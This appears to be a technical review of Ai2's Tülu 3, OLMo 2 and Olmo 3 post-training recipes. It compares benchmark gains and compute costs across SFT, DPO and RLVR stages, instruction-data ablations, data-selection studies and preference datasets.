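| PopQA | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 |
| DROP | 61.3 → 62.5 → 62.6 | 77.2 → 74.1 → 74.3 | – |
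| HumanEval | 86.2 → 83.9 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 → 95.9 |

AlpacaEval 2 accounts for a large part of the DPO gain: 1.8 of the 4.1 points at 8B, 1.9 of 3.6 at 70B and 2.2 of 2.7 at 405B. Averaged over the other benchmarks, DPO added 2.6, 1.8 and 0.6 points. In Tülu 2, DPO barely changed the average when AlpacaEval and TydiQA were excluded. In Tülu 3, DPO also raised the 8B model's scores by at least 8 points on each of MATH, TruthfulQA, IFEval and GSM8K, so the gains extended well beyond chat.

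The 8B model lost 2.3 points on HumanEval, about four of the benchmark's 164 problems, and 5.9 points on safety. The two larger models showed no comparable loss in coding. At 405B, DPO lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points and RLVR then raised it by 7.4, so nearly half of the RLVR gain made up for the loss from DPO.

At 8B, the largest gains from RLVR were on the three benchmarks it trained for: 3.3 points on GSM8K, 1.7 on MATH and 1.3 on IFEval. These gains are probably slightly inflated, because the team evaluated the model every 100 training steps and chose a checkpoint based on its MATH and IFEval scores, which favours checkpoints that scored high on those two tests by chance. The 70B model changed very little during RLVR. Its KL divergence from the DPO model stayed well below 1, which Lambert and colleagues attribute to a low learning rate.

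The pattern also holds on five benchmarks from the unseen suite, one for each skill except safety. The 8B average rose from 29.9 after SFT to 31.9 after DPO and 32.4 after RLVR. The 70B average rose from 41.0 after SFT to 44.4 after DPO and stayed there after RLVR.

### The new instruction data

To measure the effect of the new SFT mixture, Lambert and colleagues compared it with the Tülu 2 mixture on Llama 3.0 or 3.1 base models. The average rose from 48.3 to 60.1 at 8B and from 63.6 to 72.6 at 70B. These gains of 11.8 and 9.0 points are more than twice what DPO later added. (The 8B SFT model has 60.1 in this comparison and 60.6 in the stage table because the two list different MMLU and BBH scores for it.)

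The new mixture and DPO helped with different things, as the 8B results show:

| Change at 8B, in points | New SFT mixture | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +30.5 | +8.3 |
| HumanEval | +19.3 | −2.3 |
| MATH | +17.5 | +10.5 |
| GSM8K | +15.8 | +8.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | +3.5 | +21.1 |
| TruthfulQA | −2.6 | +9.3 |

Coding ability came almost entirely from the SFT data, and chat quality came mostly from DPO. Both stages improved mathematics and instruction-following. A team that cared only about AlpacaEval would reasonably have focused on preference data.

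The 11.8 points measure the change from the old mixture to the new one, not the whole contribution of SFT, which would have to be measured from the base model's scores. The new mixture also differs from the old one in several ways at once. It has almost three times as many examples, newer models wrote many of the responses, and some of its prompts were written to cover the 25 types of constraint in IFEval. Those prompts probably help explain why the IFEval score rose most.

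### What the final runs cost

We calculated the GPU-hours in the table by multiplying the number of GPUs by the hours that Lambert and colleagues report for each final run. The gain listed for SFT is relative to the Tülu 2 mixture.

| Run | 8B GPU-hours | 8B gain | 70B GPU-hours | 70B gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 32 × 6 = 192 | +11.8 | 64 × 50 = 3,200 | +9.0 |
| DPO | 8 × 10 = 80 | +4.1 | 64 × 19 = 1,216 | +3.6 |
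| Reward model | 8 × 9 = 72 | – | reused from 8B | – |
| RLVR | 8 × 65 = 520 | +0.4 | 48 × 60 = 2,880 | 0.0 |

RLVR does not use the reward model's scores, but PPO's value model starts from the reward model's weights, so training the reward model counts toward RLVR's compute. At 8B, reward model training and RLVR together used 69 percent of the total GPU-hours and raised the average by 0.4 points, while DPO used 9 percent and raised it by 4.1. At 70B, RLVR used more than twice as many GPU-hours as DPO and did not change the average.

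At 405B, each RLVR update took about 550 seconds of generation and 1,500 seconds of training, and the run used 256 GPUs for 46 hours, or 11,776 GPU-hours. The team stopped after 75 updates for lack of compute, while the MATH score was still rising. The released models took somewhat less compute than the RLVR figures suggest, because at every size the team chose a checkpoint from before the end of the run.

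The table leaves out data generation with GPT-4o and the trial runs, which both took substantial resources. The two extra 70B SFT runs with different random seeds, at 3,200 GPU-hours each, would alone have used almost as much compute as the whole 70B column. Tülu 3 also trained many models to choose the data mixtures and the strength of the KL penalty. SFT and DPO needed a good deal of this experimentation, so they took more compute per point than the table shows.

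A stage's gain also depends on the stages before it. RLVR added 3.3 points on GSM8K at 8B, where the DPO model scored 84.3, but nothing at 70B, where the DPO model already scored 93.5. If the team had run RLVR directly after SFT, RLVR might have produced some of the math improvement that the table lists under DPO. The 0.4 points measure RLVR's gain after DPO, and its gain without DPO could be larger.

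### The recipe on OLMo 2

Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, applied the recipe to Ai2's own base models, whose pretraining data are public. They left coding out of the evaluation because it was not a target skill for OLMo 2. The table therefore averages the ten remaining tests, and the Tülu 3 rows are recalculated to match. Gains are calculated from unrounded averages.

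| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR | Gain from DPO | Gain from RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 55.9 | 61.3 | 61.8 | +5.4 | +0.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 69.1 | 73.3 | 73.4 | +4.3 | +0.1 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 36.9 | 40.6 | 42.7 | +3.7 | +2.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 51.4 | 55.9 | 56.5 | +4.5 | +0.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 56.6 | 62.0 | 63.4 | +5.4 | +1.4 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 61.7 | 68.8 | 68.8 | +7.1 | 0.0 |

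In OLMo 2, DPO added more than RLVR at every size, as it had in Tülu 3. DPO again raised AlpacaEval 2 scores the most, from 10.2 to 27.9 at 7B and from 16.9 to 44.1 at 32B. The gain from DPO grew with model size in OLMo 2 but shrank with size in Tülu 3, so neither trend looks like a general rule.

At 32B, the average score did not change with RLVR because gains on other benchmarks offset a drop in safety. RLVR raised GSM8K by 1.9 points, MATH by 2.9 and IFEval by 1.8, while the safety score fell by 6.0. Excluding safety, the average rose by 0.7.

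Walsh and colleagues changed several parts of the recipe:

- They used only models with permissive licences to write the responses in the preference data, and included responses from OLMo 2's own SFT models.
- They raised the learning rates, because OLMo 2 needed much higher ones than Llama 3.1. The DPO rate at 32B was ten times the rate for Tülu 3 70B.
- For the 1B and 32B models, they kept a synthetic mathematics problem in the SFT data only if a majority of five generated solutions agreed on the answer.
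- They ran RLVR three times in a row at 13B: on the full set of prompts, then on GSM8K, then on MATH. The first run had left both mathematics scores below those of an earlier development model.
- At 1B and 32B they replaced PPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, so it needs no value model.

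The extra runs may explain why RLVR added more at 13B than at 7B. The 32B model differed from the smaller ones in its SFT data, learning rates and reinforcement learning algorithm, so the growing DPO gain cannot be attributed to size alone.

In the last phase of pretraining, Walsh and colleagues had also trained the OLMo 2 base models on instruction data and synthetic mathematics, including GSM8K's training problems and persona-based problems like those used in Tülu 3. The stage table does not include what a model learns from such data during pretraining.

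### A larger share for reinforcement learning in Olmo 3

The two main versions of Olmo 3 are Think, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. *Olmo 3* gives no averages for the Think stages, so the first row below is an average calculated from the 17 scores reported for each model. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition, LiveCodeBench consists of programming-contest problems, and IFBench is a second test of following checkable instructions. The last 32B score is for Olmo 3.1 Think, for which Ai2 continued the same reinforcement learning run from 750 steps to 2,300.

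| Test | 7B: SFT → DPO → RL | 32B: SFT → DPO → RL → longer RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 | 62.2 → 64.3 → 67.1 | 69.7 → 71.7 → 73.4 → 76.3 |
| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 → 96.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 → 78.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 → 75.1 → 75.2 | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.5 → 83.3 |
| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 → 93.8 |
| IFBench | 30.0 → 28.3 → 41.6 | 37.0 → 34.4 → 47.6 → 68.1 |
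| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 → 69.1 |

Reinforcement learning made a larger difference in these models. At 7B it added 2.8 points, compared with 2.2 from DPO. At 32B it first added 1.7, slightly less than DPO's 2.0, and the longer run brought its total to 4.6. Two tests, IFEval and IFBench, accounted for over half of the gain at 7B, and those two and safety together accounted for 83 percent of it at 32B. The AIME 2025 score also rose by 7.4 points at 32B, but the AlpacaEval 2 score lost everything it had gained from DPO.

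The 32B model's MATH score had little room to improve after SFT. It was already 95.6, compared with 35.9 for OLMo 2 32B at the same stage, because the SFT data contained long worked reasoning and the base model had already been trained on such reasoning late in pretraining.

The DPO and reinforcement learning stages had both changed since Tülu 3. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the DPO data had about 200,000 pairs, which Ai2 built so that the chosen responses were clearly better than the rejected ones. The reinforcement learning stage used a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty and about 105,000 prompts, three and a half times as many as Tülu 3 used. The prompts covered code and general chat as well as mathematics and instruction-following.

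The extension to Olmo 3.1 ran for 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours, which is over 15 times the total for the final 70B runs of Tülu 3. It raised the average score by 2.9 points, and scores were still improving when Ai2 stopped. The small RLVR gains in Tülu 3 may therefore be due as much to short runs and a narrow set of prompts as to the method.

The Instruct version departs further from the original sequence by starting SFT from the Think SFT model instead of the base model. Its scores after SFT therefore include whatever the model kept from its earlier training on reasoning, and cannot be compared directly with Tülu 3's scores after SFT. Instruct's SFT uses about 2.2 million examples, with the reasoning removed and function calls added. Its DPO stage uses about 260,000 pairs, including longer conversations and pairs chosen to encourage concise answers.

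Olmo 3 also provides direct evidence that the stages interact. Ai2 found that reinforcement learning improved the Think model more when it followed DPO than when it followed SFT directly. The 2 points in DPO's column therefore understate its value, because part of that value appears in the gain from reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, who worked on both Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, wrote in his newsletter *Interconnects* that neither SFT nor reinforcement learning was enough on its own for models of this size.

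## Which instruction data and settings mattered in supervised fine-tuning?

The new SFT mixture produced the largest gain in Tülu 3. Lambert and colleagues removed parts of the mixture one at a time, trained on smaller samples, and varied the base model and several training settings. Other groups have since trained models on the public data, which gives some of the findings an independent check.

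### How Ai2 built the mixture

Lambert and colleagues began with a Llama 3.1 model trained on the Tülu 2 mixture and looked for skills on which it trailed the best models of the time. For each of these skills, they gathered public datasets, generated synthetic ones, and trained specialist models. They kept whichever data gave the best score on that skill, ignoring all other scores. A mathematics specialist's score is a rough upper limit on how well a general model could do in mathematics with the same data. It is rough because data for one skill sometimes helps with another.

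The team then merged the specialist mixtures and trained a general model on them. They added or removed datasets where a skill still lagged, and reduced the largest sources. The first three intermediate mixtures added datasets to improve performance. The next two removed examples that overlapped with benchmarks, which lowered the scores slightly.

| Skill | Prompts | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | Persona problems (219,940), NuminaMath-TIR (64,312), OpenMathInstruct 2 (50,000) |
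| Coding | 142,275 | Evol CodeAlpaca (107,276), persona Python tasks (34,999) |
| General conversation | 116,872 | WildChat (100,000), No Robots (9,500), Open Assistant (7,132), hardcoded answers (240) |
| Safety | 110,983 | WildJailbreak (50,000), WildGuardMix (50,000), CoCoNot (10,983) |
| Knowledge | 104,982 | FLAN v2 (89,982), SciRIFF (10,000), TableGPT (5,000) |
| Multilingual | 100,000 | Aya |
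| Checkable constraints | 29,980 | Persona instructions |

Lambert and colleagues report that 57 percent of the prompts came from public sources and that they generated the other 43 percent themselves. They did not publish the experiments behind each proportion. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) criticised open recipes in general for this omission, because outsiders can copy the final proportions but cannot see which alternatives the developers tried.

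### Synthetic prompts from personas

Language models wrote about 285,000 of the prompts, or 30 percent, in response to requests that each included a persona, a short description of a person. Lambert and colleagues added the personas because a model asked for "a coding problem" many thousands of times tends to return variations on a few ideas. They used about 250,000 personas from Persona Hub, a public collection.

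One of the personas is "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks". Given this persona and a request for a coding problem, GPT-4o might write a task about rescaling the rows of a weight matrix. If the persona were a beekeeper, it might write one about hive temperatures instead. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote Python solutions to the coding problems. For mathematics, GPT-4o wrote both the problems and the step-by-step solutions.

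To generate prompts with checkable constraints, the team first wrote 33 example instructions by hand, covering all 25 types of constraint in IFEval. Each request to GPT-4o for a new prompt contained a persona and one of these examples, and a separate request produced the response. The training set is therefore close in form to the IFEval test, although its wording is new.

### What the removal experiments found

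Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8B model four times, each time leaving out one group of datasets. The table gives the change in points from the full mixture. The averages cover twelve tests, seven of which have their own row.

| | Without WildChat | Without safety data | Without persona data | Without mathematics data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts removed | 100,000 | 110,983 | 284,919 | 334,252 |
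| AlpacaEval 2 | −4.9 | 0.0 | +1.1 | −0.4 |
| IFEval | −2.7 | −1.8 | −19.2 | −2.2 |
| GSM8K | −0.4 | +0.7 | +0.6 | −12.1 |
| MATH | +0.3 | +1.1 | −1.4 | −8.0 |
| HumanEval | −0.9 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | −1.6 | −1.3 | +2.1 | +0.3 |
| Safety | +2.1 | −18.4 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Average score (full mixture: 60.1) | 58.9 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 58.2 |

The four averages fall by similar amounts, 1.2 to 2.1 points, all larger than the 0.3-point spread among five 8B runs that differed only in random seed. But the effects behind these averages differ greatly. Removing the safety data lowers the average most, and the fall in the safety score accounts for about three quarters of that drop. Scores on the other eleven tests fall by 0.6 points on average, which fits the team's description of the safety data as largely independent of the rest.

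The drop without persona data comes entirely from IFEval, which fell from 72.8 to 53.6, while the other eleven tests had a small net gain. The paper's text says that GSM8K fell along with HumanEval, MATH and IFEval, but its table shows GSM8K rising from 76.2 to 76.8. Removing the constraint prompts probably caused the IFEval drop, although they made up only about a tenth of the persona data. The 219,940 persona mathematics problems made up nearly a quarter of the whole mixture, and removing them along with the other persona data lowered the MATH score by only 1.4 points. A developer with less compute could reasonably try cutting these problems first, if the other mathematics datasets stay in.

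Removing all the mathematics data also had a narrow effect, with GSM8K and MATH accounting for about 90 percent of the lost points. Only removing WildChat, the collection of real conversations with chatbots, had a broad effect. The AlpacaEval 2 score fell the most but accounts for only a third of the net drop. Reasoning, reading and instruction-following scores also fell by 2 to 3 points. The safety score rose by 2.1 points, so real conversations may have made the model slightly more willing to answer harmful requests.

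Lambert and colleagues report no run without the 100,000 multilingual prompts, and the development suite has no multilingual benchmark that could have shown their value. They also report no separate run without FLAN v2 or with all the coding data removed.

IFEval and safety also account for the mixture's lead over another open SFT model. RLHFlow SFT V2, which another group trained on Llama 3, averaged 56.0 on the same twelve tests, 4.1 points below Tülu 3. It scored 52.7 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and 43.5 on safety, which tests whether it refuses harmful requests. On the other ten tests, RLHFlow averaged 57.6 to Tülu 3's 55.5, with higher scores on GSM8K, MATH and TruthfulQA.

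Ai2 later enlarged two of the parts that these experiments had supported when it built the SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reproduces the composition of that data, it has 302,406 WildChat prompts, three times as many as Tülu 3, and 136,833 prompts with precise instructions, over four times as many. The persona version of the precise-instruction prompts appears only in the DPO data. Ai2 also replaced responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1.

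### Did the proportions matter?

A removal experiment compares a dataset's full share with none, so it gives little guidance on whether the share should be 10 or 20 percent. In *CausalMix*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested proportions by dividing the Tülu 3 data into five domains and training 512 copies of the 0.5B Qwen 2.5 model on different mixtures. They used the results to estimate how changing each domain's share would affect the average score, given the difficulty and quality of the available data. They then trained a 7B model on 800,000 examples in proportions chosen using these estimates.

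On the benchmarks that guided the method, this model averaged 62.3, compared with 60.0 for a model trained on equal shares of the five domains. Coding rose from 53.6 to 64.4 and safety from 53.5 to 61.0, while the other four skills fell by 0.4 to 1.7 points. On benchmarks the method did not use, the equal split had the highest average of the eight mixtures, 49.6, and the optimised mixture averaged 48.0. Tuning the proportions therefore raised the average on the benchmarks that guided it without improving the model in general.

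Tang and colleagues did not train a 7B model on Ai2's proportions, so their results cannot show whether the hand-tuned mixture was better or worse than an equal split. Their estimates agree with the removal experiments on one point: instruction-following data, which in their grouping included general conversation, had the most consistently positive effect of the five domains.

### More data helped most skills but not TruthfulQA

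Lambert and colleagues also trained on smaller samples that kept the proportions of the full mixture. The average score rose with sample size up to the full mixture, with a large improvement on GSM8K, but TruthfulQA fell as the amount of data grew. The team did not go beyond 939,344 prompts because it had set others aside for preference training, so the results do not show where the gains would have stopped.

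As an independent check, Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the full Tülu 3 mixture and on a sample of about 100,000 of its examples. They did the same with SmolTalk, an open mixture of about 1.1 million examples intended for small chat models. About 70 percent of SmolTalk is conversations with several turns, compared with 5 percent of the Tülu 3 mixture. They count only one attempt at each HumanEval problem, while Ai2 allows ten, so their HumanEval scores are lower.

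| Test | Base model | Tülu 3, 100K | Tülu 3, full | SmolTalk, 100K | SmolTalk, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50.6 | 65.9 | 74.4 | 67.7 | 74.8 |
| IFEval | 12.5 | 66.0 | 74.1 | 65.7 | 74.5 |
| HumanEval | 34.8 | 50.6 | 58.5 | 52.4 | 54.5 |
| MMLU | 65.0 | 63.3 | 62.9 | 62.6 | 62.9 |
| BBH | 46.5 | 42.3 | 39.1 | 42.4 | 45.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.2 | 50.8 | 46.4 | 53.8 | 55.7 |
| Average of 14 tests | 41.7 | 48.1 | 50.3 | 48.9 | 51.4 |

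Training on a tenth of the Tülu 3 data gives about three quarters of the gain in average score that the full dataset gives. Mathematics, coding and instruction-following scores continue to improve as the rest is added, while MMLU barely changes.

The TruthfulQA score again fell, from 50.8 to 46.4, when the Tülu 3 data grew. It rose with more SmolTalk data, so longer SFT does not always lower it. The effect also depends on the base model. When Djuhera and colleagues trained a 1.7B model on the Tülu 3 data, the score rose slightly, from 43.0 with the small sample to 44.0 with the full set. The persona data may be partly responsible for the fall at 8B, since TruthfulQA rose by 2.1 points when Lambert and colleagues removed that data. DPO later raised the score well above its SFT level, so the loss mattered less for the finished Tülu 3 models.

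SmolTalk's lead of about one point over the full Tülu 3 mixture comes from TruthfulQA and BBH. Two of the 14 tests, GPQA and MuSR, have identical rows in the published table, which is almost certainly a copying error. The averages imply GPQA scores of 28 to 31, close to those in the 100,000-example runs, so the averages are probably sound. Without TruthfulQA, BBH and GPQA, the two mixtures average nearly the same, at 53.8 for Tülu 3 and 53.6 for SmolTalk.

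Djuhera and colleagues then combined the two sources. They used Llama 3.3 70B to label each example by task type and rate the quality of its prompt and response. Selecting by quality alone reduced the share of information-seeking prompts from 25 percent in Tülu 3 to 12 percent, and training on that selection gave poor coding results. They lowered the quality threshold for task types that had become scarce, and called the final mixture of 808,000 examples TuluTalk. Its average score of 51.6 is 1.3 points higher than the Tülu 3 mixture's, with 14 percent fewer examples. Much of the improvement again comes from TruthfulQA and BBH, and the HumanEval score is 2 points lower. TuluTalk also includes examples from outside the Tülu 3 mixture, so the result does not show that Ai2 could have dropped data without adding any.

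### Can a smaller subset match the full mixture?

In *MIG*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) selected 50,000 examples, about 5 percent of the Tülu 3 mixture. They labeled every example by topic and scored its quality, then built the subset one example at a time, always adding the one that contributed the most information. An example counts for more if its quality is high and for less if the subset already covers its topics well. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. ARC is a set of science questions, and the chat average combines AlpacaEval 2 with two similar tests.

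| Test | Full mixture, 939K | Selected, 50K | Random, 50K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.4 | 72.0 | 70.4 |
| HumanEval | 63.4 | 57.9 | 51.2 |
| IFEval | 67.1 | 65.1 | 61.0 |
| MMLU | 65.8 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| BBH | 63.9 | 66.4 | 64.8 |
| ARC | 69.2 | 80.0 | 74.2 |
| Average of these six | 68.8 | 67.6 | 64.3 |
| Chat average | 38.4 | 43.0 | 39.4 |

Chen and colleagues report an overall average of 55.3 for the selected subset and 53.6 for the full mixture. That average gives the three chat tests the same weight as the other six combined. The subset averages lower on those six, trailing by more than 11 points on GSM8K, and would be further behind without its large lead on ARC. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the subset and the full mixture were about level on the six tests, and the subset again led on chat. This smaller gap suggests that a base model with stronger mathematics and coding needs less of this data.

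*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) found a similar division between skills when fine-tuning OLMo 2 7B on a 50,000-example sample of the Tülu 3 data. On MMLU, models trained on random subsets scored within 1.3 points of the model trained on the whole sample, and on BBH they scored about the same. On HumanEval they scored only 30.8 to 37.5, compared with 45.9 for the whole sample. Choosing examples to cover as many kinds of prompt as possible matched the whole sample's MMLU and BBH scores with as little as 5 percent of the data. A likely explanation is that MMLU mostly measures knowledge from pretraining, so SFT only has to teach the model how to answer, whereas arithmetic and coding improve with training on many examples.

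A different test is to keep the amount of data the same and choose other examples. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, went back to the source datasets of Tülu 3 before Ai2 had cut them down, and drew 939,000 examples from them. Their method, RDS+, works as follows:

1. Collect some example questions from each target benchmark, separate from its test questions.
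2. Run the base model on each question and each candidate training example, and average the model's internal activations into one vector for each.
3. Measure the similarity between every question's vector and every candidate's.
4. Go round the benchmarks in turn, each time taking the unused candidate most similar to one of that benchmark's questions.

Llama 3.1 8B trained on this selection averaged 76.1 on seven tests, compared with 73.3 for Ai2's own SFT model. Even random selections did better than Ai2's mixture, averaging 74.6 without balancing the sources and 74.7 with equal numbers from each source.

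Ai2's curation may still have been useful, because the seven tests leave out IFEval, MATH and safety, which Ai2 had specifically targeted, and include two reading tests that it had not. RDS+ also had an advantage because it selected examples that resembled the benchmark questions. When Ivison and colleagues used it to select examples that resembled difficult chat prompts instead, the average fell to 67.3, below random selection. The results do show that hand curation brought no general improvement across skills outside its targets.

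RDS+ selected 326,000 examples from the 5.8 million in the older Tülu 2 sources. When trained on this subset, Llama 2 7B had an average score within 0.1 points of its score with the full set, and 1.4 points higher than with the hand-made Tülu 2 mixture of the same size. But most of the selection methods in the study did worse than balanced random sampling, and several got worse when they had more data to choose from.

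Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, changed the responses rather than the prompts. They took 350,400 prompts with at least two different responses across the SFT and preference data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, and for each kept the response to which the base model assigned the highest probability. After one pass over this data, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.9 on a small set of tests, compared with 32.4 for Ai2's SFT model.

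More than half of that lead comes from a single coding test, LeetCode, and the average counts AlpacaEval 2 twice. The pool also included responses that had won comparisons in the preference data, which Ai2's SFT model was not trained on. A fairer comparison, which uses the same prompts and picks a response at random from the same pool, gave 32.8, so the choice of response accounted for about 3 points. Zhang and colleagues found an effect in the same direction on Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

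No selection method has a clear lead yet. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) notes that earlier studies are hard to compare because they use different data pools, subset sizes and measures of similarity. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) found that choosing examples by length was a surprisingly strong baseline for 40,000-example subsets of the Tülu 3 mixture. A subset of 5 percent can match the full mixture on knowledge and beat it on chat, but none of these studies shows one that keeps the full mixture's mathematics and coding scores on Llama 3.1 8B.

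### The choice of base model

Lambert and colleagues trained four base models on the full SFT mixture and compared their mathematics scores. The four included models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, whose Math version had additional pretraining on mathematics.

| Base model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.5 | 76.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.4 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.7 | 91.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 56.4 | 86.3 |

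Switching from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen 2.5 7B raised the MATH score by 17.9 points with no change to the SFT data, while removing all the math datasets from the mixture lowered it by 8.0 points. The math version of Qwen beat the 70B Llama model on MATH, though not on GSM8K. Alibaba has not published Qwen's pretraining data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the advantage comes from general mathematical skill and how much from earlier exposure to similar problems.

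Chen and colleagues also evaluated both base models on other skills after training on the full mixture. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 78.1 on HumanEval and 75.2 on MMLU, compared with 63.4 and 65.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. It was slightly behind on IFEval, at 64.9 against 67.1, and both models scored about 9 on AlpacaEval 2. The base model made a large difference to knowledge, coding and harder mathematics, but little to instruction-following and chat style. Those two skills depend more on the SFT data, which fits the large IFEval drop in the removal experiments.

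### Chat templates and averaged models

A chat template is the fixed text that marks where each turn of a conversation begins and ends. Lambert and colleagues tested five templates on Llama 3.0 with an intermediate SFT mixture:

| Template | Average |
|---|---|
| Tülu, with an end-of-text marker in place of the final line break | 53.0 |
| Zephyr | 52.9 |
| Tülu 3, with the final line break removed | 52.8 |
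| Tülu 2 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3 | 51.6 |

The first four scores are too close to rank confidently. Only the Llama 3 template scored clearly lower, 1.2 points below the one the team adopted. The team rejected the top-scoring template because it could have caused inconsistencies in the later training stages.

The Tülu 3 team also tried model averaging, sometimes called a model soup, which averages the weights of several models trained from the same starting point. The models they averaged were trained with different random seeds. At 8B, the best averaged model scored 60.2 and the best single run scored 60.1. At 70B, the scores were 72.5 and 72.6. The team therefore released the best single run at each size. All the models in these tests were trained on the same data, so the results do not rule out a benefit from averaging models trained on different skills.

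### A fault in how the loss was averaged

Early in the project, models trained with Ai2's Open-Instruct code scored lower than models trained with its separate code for TPUs, Google's AI chips. Lambert and colleagues traced most of the gap to how the Transformers library averaged the loss over a batch. When a batch is too large for memory, the software can use gradient accumulation, which splits the batch into parts, processes them one after another, and updates the model once at the end.

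Suppose a batch contains two responses. One has 10 tokens with an average loss of 2 per token, for a total of 20. The other has 990 tokens with an average loss of 1, for a total of 990. If the software processes them together, it divides the total loss by the total number of tokens:

$$L_{\text{together}}=\frac{20+990}{10+990}=1.01$$

If it processes them separately, it averages each response first and then averages the two results:

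$$L_{\text{separate}}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{20}{10}+\frac{990}{990}\right)=1.5$$

In the first calculation, every token has equal weight, so the short response contributes 1 percent of the total. In the second, each response has equal weight, so a token in the short response counts 99 times as much as a token in the long one. Either weighting could be reasonable, but the weighting changed with how the software divided the batch, so two runs with the same data and batch size could train differently. Splitting a batch across several GPUs caused a similar problem.

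The team solved this by adding up the losses without dividing. The total in the example is then 1,010 however the software splits the batch, and every token has equal weight. Because the sum is much larger than an average, it needs its own learning rate. Lambert and colleagues compared loss types and learning rates by training Llama 3.0 on the Tülu 2 mixture. The summed loss with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best, and training for more than two passes over the data didn't improve results further. They used these settings for the final 8B model and lowered the learning rate to 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the 70B model.

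Because every token has equal weight in the training loss, a dataset with long responses influences training more than its number of prompts suggests. Mathematics supplied 36 percent of the prompts, but its share of the loss depends on how long its solutions are compared with the other responses.

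## Which preference data worked best, and did the model's own answers help?

The result of preference training depends on the prompts, which models wrote the responses, and how the better response was chosen. Ivison and colleagues compared public preference datasets in 2024. Lambert and colleagues then built new data for Tülu 3, including some responses from the SFT model itself.

### Fourteen datasets on one starting model

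Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO on each dataset separately. They counted UltraFeedback twice because they turned its ratings into pairs in two ways.

| Dataset | Who or what judged | Pairs | Truthfulness | Instruction-following | Average of six categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, average of aspect ratings | Models | 60,908 | 69.3 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
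| UltraFeedback, overall score | Models | 60,908 | 67.6 | 51.1 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | Models | 180,099 | 68.2 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 65.6 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 60.3 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Web votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Capybara | Models | 7,563 | 57.5 | 46.1 | 57.2 |
| Orca Pairs | Models | 12,859 | 57.9 | 46.2 | 57.2 |
| SHP-2 | Web votes | 500,000 | 62.2 | 45.6 | 56.9 |
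| PRM800k | People | 6,949 | 54.7 | 43.4 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | Models | 19,465 | 57.7 | 46.3 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | People | 9,686 | 56.1 | 44.5 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 58.5 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 56.7 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

The best dataset raised truthfulness by 12.7 points and instruction-following by 8.6. Every model scored within a point of the SFT model on MMLU. Ivison and colleagues concluded that existing preference data improves chat ability and style but does little to teach new facts.

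They also concluded that synthetic data works best. That holds for UltraFeedback and Nectar, but the other three model-judged datasets scored below the human-judged datasets HH-RLHF and HelpSteer. Some of UltraFeedback's lead may also come from GPT-4 both rating its responses and judging the AlpacaEval comparisons that count toward instruction-following. The Chatbot Arena datasets came last only because training on them sharply lowered safety. On the other five categories alone, the 2023 version would rank fourth.

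The source of the preference data mattered more than its size. HelpSteer gave almost the same average as HH-RLHF with one-seventeenth as many pairs, although the two improved different skills. HH-RLHF was 5.3 points ahead on truthfulness, while HelpSteer was 2.9 ahead on coding and 2.2 on reasoning. When Ivison and colleagues cut the larger datasets to UltraFeedback's 60,908 pairs, the average fell from 58.1 to 57.8 for HH-RLHF, from 59.2 to 58.4 for Nectar and from 57.8 to 56.7 for StackExchange. At equal size, UltraFeedback was 2.6 points ahead of Nectar. It may have had a small advantage, because the team chose the DPO settings in pilot runs on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF.

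### Why UltraFeedback did well

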